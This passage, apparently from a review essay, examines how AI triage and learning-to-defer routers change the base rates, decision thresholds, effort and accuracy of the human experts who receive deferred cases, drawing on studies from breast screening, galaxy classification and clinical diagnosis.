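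Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In their first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T, with feedback after each one, increased detection in the original 250 without a measurable rise in false alarms.

Becker and colleagues interpret this as improved discriminability. But false alarms were so rare, at about 1%, that a threshold change would have been hard to see. In a later experiment, the added displays raised detection from 68% to 76%. A lower threshold could have produced that increase while adding less than one false alarm per 100 displays.

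Eye tracking supports their interpretation better. With the added displays, people were less likely to miss a target by never looking at it, but they were no better at recognising targets they did look at. They seemed to direct their search towards shapes like those they had recently found.

Adding positive cases may improve detection only of the kind of target added. When students searched for Ts and Os, adding displays that contained only one of the letters didn't improve their detection of the other. A hospital that inserted only mammograms with obvious masses might therefore not improve detection of faint calcifications. Many countries already require a similar method in airports, where software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. So far, they have used it mainly to train screeners and check their performance.

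The number of cases that must be added to a routed list to restore the original base rate depends on whether routing raised or lowered that rate. In the version of the breast screening example where the software also removed most of the clear cancers, the radiologists received 2,945 screens, 7 of them with cancer. Adding 11 known cancers would restore the original base rate of 0.6%. If the software closes only normal screens, the radiologists receive 57 cancers among 3,000 screens, and restoring the base rate would take about 6,500 extra normal screens. The software had removed only 7,000 screens, so the hospital would lose almost all the time it had saved.

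Inserting cases to restore the old base rate isn't always a good idea. If the router has information that the radiologist lacks, she should move her threshold, and the inserted cases would reverse that move.

Other researchers have tried changing rewards or feedback instead of the base rate. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards, but frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misleading people about their own errors can also help. A hospital could hardly give its radiologists false feedback, but it could show them their real misses more often.

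Adding a second reader, a more conventional remedy, has had mixed results. Wolfe's group found that it didn't reduce the prevalence effect, partly because two people tend to miss the same targets. Kunar cites work in which two people reading mammograms separately showed less of the usual shift in threshold. When two people read together in the same room, they instead became better at telling positive cases from negative ones.

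AI advice can shift the threshold too. In the Swedish study, the same three radiologists reread the mammograms six weeks after the first readings, with an AI score for each one. An earlier study had calibrated the AI system's cut-off to match the average radiologist's specificity in ordinary screening. With the score, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 81% to 75% and their specificity rose from 67% to 86%. The calibration probably moved their threshold back towards its usual place, but the score also gave them new information, since their d′ rose from 1.3 to about 1.8. They also dropped some correct findings because of the score. With it, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed.

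A hospital could also ask the radiologist to rate each image from 0 to 100 and choose the cut-off for a recall itself. But in the data from Gur's group, ratings of the same images shifted with the base rate, so the base rate would still have some effect on recalls if the cut-off were fixed. The hospital would have to reset the cut-off whenever the router changed, using cases from the new list whose true diagnosis it knew.

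## What people assume about the cases they are sent

The best threshold depends on the true share of positive cases, but an expert can act only on the share she believes in. Call the true base rate p and the one she believes p̂. If she otherwise follows the best-threshold formula, her threshold will be too high by

$$\frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\right]$$

A negative result means that it is too low.

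In the breast screening example, suppose again that the software relied on a genetic test the radiologist can't see. If nobody tells her that routing has raised the base rate of cancer in the cases she reads from 0.6% to 1.9%, she may keep her old threshold and detect 85% of the cancers instead of 93%. She might eventually learn the new rate from experience, but only about two in a hundred of her screens show cancer, and she rarely finds out right away which ones.

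### An experiment with deferred galaxies

Pesenti and colleagues ran their user study to find out how people cope with a deferred set when they don't know what is in it. Each of the 226 online participants sorted 150 galaxy images, all deferred by the Realizable Surrogate router, into smooth and non-smooth (those with visible structure such as spiral arms). Participants read beforehand that a model had passed all 150 to a human, but not how many belonged to each class. They never learned whether their answers were right.

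Half of the galaxies were smooth for 73 participants, 90% were smooth for another 72, and 10% were smooth for the remaining 81. The researchers had already removed poor images, galaxies seen edge-on and those on which fewer than 60% of the original annotators agreed. Every group's images came from the same pools of 135 smooth and 135 non-smooth galaxies, so differences between the groups' accuracy on either type are unlikely to come from the images themselves.

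| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% | 75% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% | 66% |

The two approximate figures follow from the overall averages. Participants did worst on whichever class was in the majority. The difference between 72% and 79% on smooth galaxies could be due to chance, but the other differences from the balanced group were statistically significant.

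Most of the loss in overall accuracy came from a change in how people judged the images. The two uneven groups were right on 65% and 66% of their images. If they had judged each class as well as the balanced group did, they would have been right on about 73% and 77%. Someone who always gave the majority answer would have been right on 90%.

The figures work out to a d′ of 1.4 in the balanced group, 1.4 in the group with mostly smooth galaxies and 1.2 in the third group. Participants therefore distinguished the classes about equally well in all three groups, and the groups differed mainly in their threshold. Participants who saw 90% smooth galaxies used a threshold that, according to the best-threshold formula, would have been best for a set with about 37% smooth galaxies.

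Participants were less willing to give the majority answer than they would have been in a balanced set, and a mistaken belief in an even split can't explain this on its own. They may well have expected equal numbers, because they had seen six examples of each class before they started. But if they had held firmly to that belief, they would have used the same threshold as the balanced group and recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies, not 62%.

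### Doubting a long run of one answer

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the participants behaved like students who notice that the answer to several exam questions in a row is B. Students who expect a mixture may abandon a correct answer to break the run, which psychologists call the test-taker's effect. Similarly, a participant who had answered "smooth" eight times in a row might call the next galaxy non-smooth because another smooth one seemed unlikely.

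To explore this idea, the researchers looked at images where a participant's answer differed from their previous one. In both uneven groups, these switches were correct less often after longer runs of the same answer. The balanced group showed no such decline. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and don't consider it conclusive.

The same pattern would appear if participants ignored runs. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, participants answered "smooth" on about 57% of the images, so most long runs were of "smooth" answers and ended with a switch to "non-smooth". Only about 20% of the "non-smooth" answers were correct, because so few of the galaxies were non-smooth.

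Someone who judged every image separately, with this group's accuracy on each class, would be right on about 64% of her switches after a single answer but about 43% after a run of five. In the balanced group, both answers were about equally reliable, so the length of the run would make almost no difference. Comparing answers to the same image after long and short runs of "smooth" would be a better test.

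Accuracy also stayed level from the first 50 images to the last 50. Participants evidently didn't learn the true split as they went along, and whatever moved their thresholds must have done so early.

### Categories that widen when examples become rare

The galaxy result is the opposite of the prevalence effect, in which people miss more of whatever is rare. It is closer to a finding by Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In their study, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, half of the dots came from the blue end throughout. For the others, that share fell from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots.

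When blue dots became rare, students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. The change was largest for colours in the middle of the range. Students who saw a constant share of blue dots didn't change their answers. In another experiment, when the share of blue dots rose from 6% to 50%, people became less willing to call a dot blue.

Levari and colleagues found the same widening with more complicated judgements. People called more of the neutral faces threatening when threatening faces became rare, and they rejected more of the ethically ambiguous research proposals when unethical ones became rare.

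The effect persisted when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common. It also persisted when they asked students to answer consistently and offered $10 to the five who did so best.

Levari and colleagues suggest that people judge each item against others they have seen recently. After a long series of purple dots, a bluish-purple one looks bluer. Similarly, a galaxy with a faint trace of structure might look non-smooth after many smooth ones. This explanation doesn't require any belief about the base rate, which could be why forewarning people didn't help.

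### Feedback and knowledge of the base rate

Feedback is the best-supported explanation for why rarity sometimes narrows a category and sometimes widens it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues tested this directly with similar coloured dots in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both series, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Once blue was rare, people called fewer of the same dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. Their d′ hardly changed in either series.

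Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to what people know about their own answers. Someone who notices that she is saying "not blue" more and more often can conclude either that blue dots have become rarer or that she has become too strict. Without feedback, she may suspect that she is too strict and lower her threshold for calling a dot blue. With feedback, she sees that a growing share of her mistakes are false alarms, so she raises it.

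This explanation also fits the galaxy study, and it doesn't depend on runs of identical answers. A participant who expected a fairly even mix and kept answering "smooth" could have concluded that she was saying it too often. She would then have wanted more evidence before calling a galaxy smooth, even right after answering "non-smooth".

Feedback reveals the base rate, but it also shows people where the experimenter draws the line between blue and purple, which they could otherwise place wherever they liked. Studies that give people the base rate without feedback help to separate these two effects. In Trueblood's work on blood cells, people knew the base rate before each block of images and received no feedback on their answers. They still became less willing to report abnormal cells when those cells were rare.

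Radiologists in routine breast screening get little immediate feedback either, but they know that cancer is rare. This could explain why the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers in routine work, while the galaxy participants did best on the rare class. The explanation also fits the finding that radiologists who expected more abnormalities called too many chest X-rays abnormal.

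Levari's forewarned students fit less neatly, since they knew that blue dots would become less common and still widened what they counted as blue. But they knew only the direction of the change, while Trueblood's participants had an actual number for each block. A person who knows only the direction might expect 40% blue dots when the true figure is 6%.

Whether people's categories widen may also depend on whether the question has a definite right answer. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) point out in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* that most people agree on whether an object is a gun but can reasonably disagree on whether a colour is blue. In the earlier work they review, categories widened reliably when people judged colours without feedback or knowledge of the base rate. When people judged whether two photographs showed the same face, a question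 that does have a right answer, one study found a clear widening, another a small one and a third no significant change.

### Searching and classifying

The type of task may also be part of the explanation, since most experiments on the prevalence effect ask people to search a cluttered image, while the dot and galaxy experiments ask them to classify a single object. It can't be the whole explanation, because Lyu and colleagues produced both effects with the same dots. Checking faces against identity documents doesn't involve searching for a hidden object either, yet in *When experience does not promote expertise* and *You shall not pass*, feedback shifted people's thresholds when fakes were rare.

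The type of task may still affect what happens without feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which rarity made people watching for road hazards less willing to report them, but only when they received feedback. Without feedback, rarity made them more willing to report hazards, but not by enough to count as a widening of the category. People searching for a rare target may also give up too early, and the resulting misses could hide a lower threshold for reporting it.

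Experience seems to make these shifts smaller without changing their direction. In the study of blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that often indicate leukaemia, both novices and medical professionals raised their thresholds when blasts were rare and they got feedback, but the professionals raised theirs less. Without feedback, neither group changed much. Lyu and colleagues also cite work with fingerprint examiners, who showed the prevalence effect with feedback and no shift in either direction without it.

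Radiologists train for years on cases with known answers but seldom get quick feedback on new ones, so they resemble the fingerprint examiners more than the galaxy participants. Their thresholds will therefore most likely stay near their old levels at first, however the router changes the base rate. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments gave experts a routed set of cases.

### Expectations carried over from earlier cases

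People can keep an old threshold for a long time after the base rate changes. In the blast-cell study, 12 novices first judged images with feedback, and by the end of that series 20% of the cells were blasts. They then moved straight to a series without feedback in which half the cells were blasts. Over the next 120 images, their threshold stayed about 0.9 standard deviations above the neutral midpoint and showed no downward trend.

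*How one block of trials influences the next* reports a similar effect in a large online study of skin lesions. After a block with few targets and with feedback, people were less willing to report a target in the next block. Without feedback, this study also found no prevalence effect, or perhaps a weak reversal.

The same situation could arise if a hospital updated its software overnight and the new router sent radiologists mostly ill patients, where the old one had sent mostly healthy ones. The radiologists could keep using the thresholds they learned on the old list for some time, especially if nobody told them about the update. Their accuracy in the first week would then be a poor estimate of their accuracy a few months later.

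### Telling people that the model deferred

Every participant in the galaxy study knew that a model had deferred the images, so the study can't show whether that knowledge mattered. In their experiment with wildlife photographs, Bondi and colleagues varied whether participants were told about the deferral. Each of the 198 participants saw 80 deferred photographs, 20 with each of four messages, and judged whether an animal was present. Half of the photographs contained an animal.

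| Message | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Notice of deferral only | 61.9% |
| Notice of deferral and the model's prediction | about 58.9% |
| No message | 58.4% |
| The model's prediction only | about 56.4% |

Telling participants only that the system had deferred a photograph raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points compared with no message. Bondi and colleagues think participants may have inferred that these photographs were difficult and concentrated harder, but the study didn't measure how long people took. Participants also knew that the system deferred only some photographs, so they may have assumed that a photograph without the message was easy, which would exaggerate the message's benefit.

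Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall because participants followed it even when it was wrong. Compared with no message, showing only the prediction lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when the model was wrong and raised it by 5.1 points when the model was right. The researchers had chosen photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, but it was right on 57.7% of all the photographs that the router deferred. If the gains and losses stayed the same, showing the prediction on all deferred photographs would lower accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.8.

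Bondi and colleagues don't expect these results to hold for every dataset or level of expertise. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the notice, but they responded somewhat differently to the combinations of messages.

A larger experiment found that telling clinicians an AI system has deferred a case can change which mistakes they make. In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians from nine US states to assess hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were contributing, and then chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three conditions, or none.

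Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. In the AI stage, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of most of its bad predictions. The researchers picked the predictions to hide by hand, so that the results wouldn't depend on the quality of a particular router. The table covers only the 28 predictions selected for hiding, on which the model was right about 10% of the time.

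| | No AI | Prediction shown | Notice of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False-positive rate, diagnosis | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment accuracy | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| False-positive rate, treatment | 38% | 53% | 40% |

Hiding the bad predictions brought diagnostic accuracy almost back to its level without AI. But clinicians who saw the notice missed 46% of conditions, compared with 39% without AI, and made fewer false-positive diagnoses. From these figures, d′ works out at about 0.9 both with the notice and without AI, which suggests the clinicians could recognise the conditions equally well but had raised their threshold for diagnosing them by about 0.2 standard deviations.

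Missed treatments rose to 35% above the level without AI, which was a statistically significant increase. Missed diagnoses also rose, but that increase was not statistically significant. A higher threshold can't fully explain the missed treatments, because it should also have reduced unnecessary treatment, which stayed about the same.

The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference. Clinicians who saw a notice for one condition usually also saw the model's predictions for the patient's other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that those other conditions may have come to mind more easily and seemed more likely. Bondi's participants answered only one question about each photograph, so they could not have been influenced in this way.

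Some clinicians may instead have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. To prevent this, the researchers required each clinician in the deferral group to identify the correct meaning of the message before continuing. It meant that the model might or might not have predicted that the condition was present. Clinicians may still not have kept this in mind while assessing patients. They also rated cases as slightly harder when they saw a notice, so they may have reasoned about those cases differently.

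If anything, a condition in this experiment was more likely to be present when the AI deferred. Judging by how often the most common answer was correct, about half of the 28 hidden conditions were present, compared with probably a third of all the conditions in the study. The clinicians could not have known this from the message.

How likely a deferred patient is to be ill depends on the router. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 3.2% of patients, 22% of the deferred patients were ill. A radiologist would greatly overestimate the risk if she took "the model is unsure" to mean a 50% chance of illness, and would underestimate it if she took the phrase to mean that the model found nothing.

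If a router compares the model with the expert, a deferral might mean only that she is more likely to be right, and the model could still be quite confident about the case. She can't learn from the notice in either system whether the image is ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. If all the cases on her list are deferred, a notice on each one can't help her tell them apart.

Pesenti and colleagues propose warning people that a deferred set may contain unequal numbers of each class. A general warning may do little, judging by Levari's forewarned students. A hospital would probably do better to give the actual share of positive cases, as Trueblood did. The radiologist would also need to know whether the router used the same evidence as she does, because that also affects how she should change her threshold.

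## Whether people work harder on routed cases

A router can also change how long an expert spends on each case. If experts work harder on deferred cases, as Bondi's participants may have done, their accuracy on such cases before the router was introduced will underestimate their accuracy with it.

### When more time is worth spending

Suppose a radiologist keeps looking at an X-ray for as long as the expected gain in accuracy repays the time. Let a(t) be her chance of being right after t seconds, v the value she places on a correct answer and q the cost of a second of her time. She stops when

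$$v\,a'(t)=q$$

where a′(t) is the rate at which her accuracy is still rising. The table shows her chance of being right on three invented X-rays. Her time is valuable enough that another half-minute is worthwhile only if it adds at least 3 percentage points.

| X-ray | First glance | 30 s | 60 s | 90 s | 120 s | 150 s | Stops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 30 s |
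| Subtle | 60% | 70% | 78% | 84% | 88% | 90% | 120 s |
| Blurred | 50% | 51% | 52% | 52% | 52% | 52% | First glance |

She spends longer on the subtle X-ray than on the clear one, but gives up on the blurred one immediately because looking longer would hardly help.

If a router takes the clear X-rays off a radiologist's list, her average time per X-ray may rise although she treats each one as before, which is a composition effect on time. With fewer X-rays to read, she may also be less hurried and spend longer on the same X-ray, which is a behavioural effect. For example, if she will now spend another half-minute to gain only 2 percentage points of accuracy, she spends 150 seconds on the subtle X-ray, and her accuracy on it rises from 88% to 90%.

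Her effort also depends on what she expects, since she may not be able to tell at a glance whether an X-ray is subtle or blurred. If 40% of her list is subtle and the rest blurred, the first half-minute adds 4.6 points on average, so she looks. If only 10% is subtle, it adds 1.9 points, and she gives up on every X-ray, including those she could have read correctly. She would do the same if she wrongly believed that most deferred X-rays were blurred.

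There is some evidence that effort rises with difficulty. In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), people making content-moderation decisions about pairs of posts took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur. They also tended to take longer when the two posts were closer in offensiveness. People might have spent less time on near-ties, since more thought may gain little there, so the longer times are mild evidence against a sharp fall in effort on the hardest cases.

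Other evidence suggests that people do sometimes give up. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that workers who intervened did substantially worse in chats that had become emotionally heated, partly because they became less engaged after stepping in. They may have thought these customers could not be satisfied, or found them unpleasant to deal with.

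How people view the AI may also affect how hard they work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which workers who said AI complemented their effort worked harder after it was introduced, while those who said it replaced their effort did not. That study was about AI at work in general, so it is only weak evidence of how experts respond to a router.

### Giving the freed time to the remaining cases

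Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, argued that automating a case has a benefit beyond the case itself, because it frees human effort for others. They proposed minimising the total error

$$\sum_{x\in S} g(x)+\sum_{x\in T} f(x,k_x)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{x\in T}k_x\le B$$

The model decides the cases in S and defers those in T to humans. The model's error on case x is g(x), and the human error after k units of effort is f(x, k). A unit could be a minute of one doctor's time or one more doctor's opinion, and B is the total effort available.

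In the simplest version, people divide their effort equally among the deferred cases. If they used to give each case one unit and the model takes a share α of the cases, each remaining case gets 1/(1 − α) units. The system then ranks the cases by a triage score,

$$\tau_\alpha(x)=f\!\left(x,\tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)-g(x)$$

and automates those with the highest scores, where the human's error most exceeds the model's. It repeats this for different values of α and keeps the best.

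Having more time for each case can change which cases a router should defer to an expert. Suppose the model is right on 80% of a certain kind of X-ray, while a radiologist is right on 78% if she has two minutes for each and 84% if she has four. If she has two minutes, the model should keep these X-rays. But if the model takes half of the hospital's X-rays and she spends the freed time on the rest, she has four minutes for each, and the router should send this kind to her. Her accuracy on one X-ray depends on how many others the model takes, so the router can't use a fixed figure for it.

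Raghu and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The task was to decide whether the patient needed to see a specialist. Several doctors had graded each photograph independently, and a group of doctors had then discussed it and agreed on a final grade, which served as the correct answer.

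Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the model about 4% of the time. Combining them cut the error rate to about 3.5%, although the doctors were less likely to err than the model on only about 5% of the photographs. The researchers could also pick out 44% of the photographs on which the model made no errors, so doctors' time on those could not have improved accuracy.

However, Raghu and colleagues only simulated the reallocation of effort, so no doctor looked at a photograph for longer because a model had handled the others. For the photographs left to humans, the researchers drew extra grades from those that doctors had already given and took the majority answer. If the model decided half of the photographs, for example, each of the others got two grades instead of one.

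The 3.5% figure therefore shows what the hospital could achieve by arranging for more opinions. Giving one doctor twice the time might help less than using two doctors, because one doctor could repeat her own mistake.

A hospital might also use the freed time for other work. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, estimated that reading screening mammograms takes 9% of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres. Two radiologists read each mammogram, so replacing one of them with AI would free about 4.5% of that working time. If the share of women recalled for more tests rose from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than the AI had saved.

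### Deferred images compared with random ones

In one experiment, people did much better on real deferred cases than on random ones. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 196 online participants to sort 20 noisy photographs into 16 classes, such as bears and boats. The router used Raghu and colleagues' method, which deferred an image when it estimated that a person was more likely than the model to classify it correctly. Two groups saw deferred images, but only one of those groups knew the images had been deferred. The third group saw images chosen at random from the whole test set.

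| | Deferred, told | Deferred, not told | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.5% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| Satisfaction with the task (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.62 | 3.35 |
| Confidence in own ability (1 to 7) | 5.29 | 5.37 | 4.63 |

The model was right on only 60% of the images it deferred to the first group. When that group answered the deferred images and the model answered the rest, accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 75.8% for the model alone. These figures imply that the model deferred about 17% of the images.

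The first and third groups saw different images, so the 17-point difference between them is not evidence that people worked harder. The router had picked images that people tend to recognise, so accuracy should have risen even if nobody changed how they worked. The study reports no measure of time or effort. Telling people about the deferral made no detectable difference to any of the three results.

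Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to confidence. But in their analysis, the told group got 3.44 more of the 20 images right than the random group after adjustment for traits such as age, and greater confidence accounted for only 0.47 of those. Even 0.47 may be an overestimate, because participants rated their confidence after they had finished, and people who have just sorted easier images will feel more capable.

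Each person in the random group would have seen about three images that the router would have deferred. Comparing the groups' accuracy on those images would show whether people classify the same image more accurately when the rest of their set was also deferred.

### Referrals that depend on task load

A router that sends too many cases can leave the expert too little time for each one. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, designed a router that accounts for this. For each allowed number of referrals, it estimates how much referring each case would reduce the expected loss from errors, and picks the cases with the largest reductions. It then uses the number of referrals that gives the largest total reduction.

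One study used a simulated radar screen. Participants had two minutes per round to classify objects as hostile or not, using written rules. In the first experiment, 18 people had 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects to classify in each round, and the system guessed the answer for any object they hadn't reached.

The results roughly matched a simple model in which a person takes 12 seconds per object, completes ten and leaves the rest to the system's guesses. Accuracy under heavy loads may therefore have fallen mainly because people ran out of time rather than because they became careless. Kaza and colleagues excluded 10 participants who completed fewer than 55% of their objects, so a typical group would probably cope less well.

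The effect on referrals can be large. Suppose a miss loses 12 points and a false alarm loses 8, as in the second experiment, and the system estimates a 40% chance that an object is hostile. If the system decides by itself, it loses 4.8 points on average. Referring the object saves about 4.0 points if the operator has ten objects or fewer and follows the rules correctly. If she has 15, it saves only 2.6 points under the simple model.

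In the second experiment, 14 other people worked through 24 rounds based on 12 batches of 30 objects. For each batch, the researchers compared the new router with a "blind" one that always referred seven objects at random. The new router referred a varying number, rarely more than nine. Its average cost of errors was lower, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance.

But the blind router had also used the measurements from the first experiment to choose its fixed load of seven. The improvement therefore mainly shows the value of choosing the right objects, and is only weak evidence of the value of allowing for task load. In the researchers' simulations, a router that chose objects well but always referred the same number did almost as well as the full version.

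Kaza and colleagues also found that participants' sensitivity and specificity at each load were similar in the two experiments, although a router selected the objects in half of the second experiment's rounds. This suggests that selection alone didn't change how people judged, but the evidence is weak because the objects were similarly complex and the rules left little room for judgement.

### Reading times in breast screening

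Field data from Germany show how removing easy cases could raise the average time per case without anyone working harder. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues studied software that tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal. Radiologists still read these, but spent an average of 39 seconds on each, compared with 67 seconds on the others.

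About 59% of the examinations in the AI group had the tag, so the overall average was roughly 50 seconds. If the software had closed the tagged examinations by itself, the average would have risen by a third, to 67 seconds, with no change in how radiologists read any examination. A hospital looking only at the averages might think its radiologists had become more careful.

Forecasts of the time saved also need to allow for this. *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* assumes that delegating normal examinations to AI would halve the time spent reading mammograms, partly because studies suggest that up to half of mammograms need no human review. At the German reading times, removing half of all examinations, all tagged as normal, would save only about 39% of the time.

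The tag itself may have made radiologists read faster, and Eisemann and colleagues couldn't measure reading times in the group without AI. The data therefore can't show how much of the difference came from easier images.

People can also be quick with cases that software flags as suspicious. At a screening service in Aberdeen, AI flagged 1,345 examinations that the usual two readers had decided not to recall, and the service reviewed them again. Of these reviews, 63% took 30 seconds or less, while an ordinary reading takes about 59 seconds (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Reviewers often needed only to check that the area hadn't changed since an earlier mammogram.

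Reviewers recalled 0.8% of women when the review took up to 30 seconds, 5.3% when it took 30 to 60 seconds and 16.7% when it took one to two minutes. This fits the effort model, since reviewers seem to have spent more time where the answer was in doubt. It doesn't show that spending longer on the quick cases would have found more cancers.

None of these studies timed comparable cases before and after a router removed the easy ones, so they can't show whether radiologists work harder on those that remain. Hovda and colleagues are uncertain whether AI support will make readings shorter or longer.

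### Losing the easy cases

Easy cases may also give experts a rest. At the German reading times, a radiologist reads about 71 examinations an hour, 29 of them without the normal tag. If the software closed the tagged ones, she would read about 54 untagged examinations an hour. Nearly doubling the number of harder cases could tire her sooner. Fatigue-aware routers, such as one cited by Mou and colleagues, are meant to address this problem. Simulations usually leave fatigue out, and de Vries and colleagues acknowledge that theirs assume workload doesn't affect readers' performance.

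Nash and colleagues fear that losing easy cases could also shift radiologists' idea of what is normal. In breast screening, a router would remove the clearest normal examinations but leave many other normal ones. Fewer than 2% of the untagged examinations in the German AI group led to a cancer diagnosis, so radiologists would still see mostly healthy women. They would first lose familiarity with what an obviously healthy breast looks like.

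A one-sided list could also encourage shortcuts. Pesenti and colleagues imagine an airport screener who receives only scans of pointed but harmless objects, learns to dismiss them quickly and then lets a dangerous one through. Their galaxy study didn't find this pattern, but each participant saw only 150 images, which is too few to show how a radiologist's idea of normal might change over months of reading a routed list.

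## What breast screening shows when AI sorts the reading list

Breast screening has the most field evidence on how experts perform after AI has sorted their cases. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists decides whether to recall her. When AI is used for triage, the software's score determines how many radiologists, if any, read each examination. AI can also replace one of the two readers or mark suspicious areas for them, but these uses don't change which mammograms a radiologist reads.

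### Three triage workflows

In the simplest workflow, the software closes low-scoring examinations as normal and passes the rest to one or two radiologists. In PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, the software tagged 57% of 461,818 examinations as normal, and radiologists found cancer in only 45 of those. If the software had closed them all, the share of examinations with a detected cancer among those radiologists read would have risen from 0.6% to 1.4%. The healthy women left for them to assess would also have been the ones whose mammograms looked least clearly normal.

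In another workflow, radiologists read every examination, but the AI score determines whether one or two radiologists read it. The Swedish MASAI trial sent examinations with the highest score, 10, to two radiologists and the rest to one. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, ran the same version of the software on past Norwegian examinations. The software gave a score of 10 to 93% of the cancers that screening had detected, but to 9% of the examinations with a negative outcome.

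Suppose screening can detect a cancer in 0.6% of women. With the Norwegian shares, about one in 17 of the examinations read by two radiologists would show cancer, but only one in 2,000 of those read by one. Across all readings, the base rate would rise from 0.6% to about 1.1%. A radiologist who reads the two groups in separate sessions would therefore have a very different base rate in each.

The third workflow, decision referral, uses two thresholds. The software closes examinations below the lower threshold as normal and treats those above the upper one as suspicious, so radiologists decide only the uncertain ones in between. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) reports that cancer was about as common among the referred examinations as in the whole population. The case mix still changes, because the referred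 examinations exclude the most clearly normal and most clearly suspicious ones.

### Simulations that reuse old readings

Leibig and colleagues tested decision referral on past examinations from German screening sites. They used the software's answer where its confidence was high and the radiologist's original answer otherwise. At two sites not involved in developing the software, this combination had a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 94.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for a single radiologist. The software alone classified 63% of examinations as normal. When it decided every examination alone, it did worse than the average radiologist.

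The data included only cancers that double reading had found, so the true sensitivities would be lower.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how the radiologists did on the referred examinations. If the thresholds worked as well at the new sites as during development, and cancer was exactly as common in the referred set as in the whole set, the software would have caught about 62% of the cancers, wrongly closed 3% and referred 35%. To bring overall detection to 89.8%, radiologists must have detected about 79% of the referred cancers, compared with 87% of all cancers. By the same reasoning, their specificity was about 89% on the referred examinations and 93% on all of them.

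Both drops are entirely composition effects. The radiologists gave their answers while reading the full list, and the simulation uses their accuracy from that setting, a(x; π₀), for each referred examination, which sets the behavioural effect to zero. Leibig and colleagues write that their assumptions let them avoid "hypothesising about and accounting for human–AI interactions". They discuss what would happen if radiologists overruled the software's confident answers, but a change in how radiologists read the referred examinations could matter just as much. Because the referred set contains about 35% of the cancers, a fall of about 7 points in the radiologists' sensitivity on it would cancel the whole gain in sensitivity. A fall of about 3 points in their specificity on it would cancel the gain in specificity.

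In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) developed CoDoC, a learning-to-defer router that works with existing diagnostic software and needs only a score from that software. It uses clinicians' answers on past cases to estimate the scores at which clinicians do better than the software, given how much the hospital values sensitivity relative to specificity, and it defers cases with those scores to clinicians. Because cancers are rare, it smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores to avoid fitting its thresholds to a handful of patients.

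On examinations from 25,856 women in the UK, one version of CoDoC raised sensitivity from 67.6% with ordinary double reading to 71.0%, but lowered specificity by about one percentage point. Another version kept sensitivity about the same, raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9%, and cut the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. These sensitivities are lower than those Leibig and colleagues reported, partly because the calculation includes every cancer found within 39 months.

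Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with another company's software, at a new hospital, and with radiologists whose answers it had not been trained on. It did well in every test. But in each one, the human answers came from clinicians who had read their ordinary lists, so the tests did not measure what happens when the list changes.

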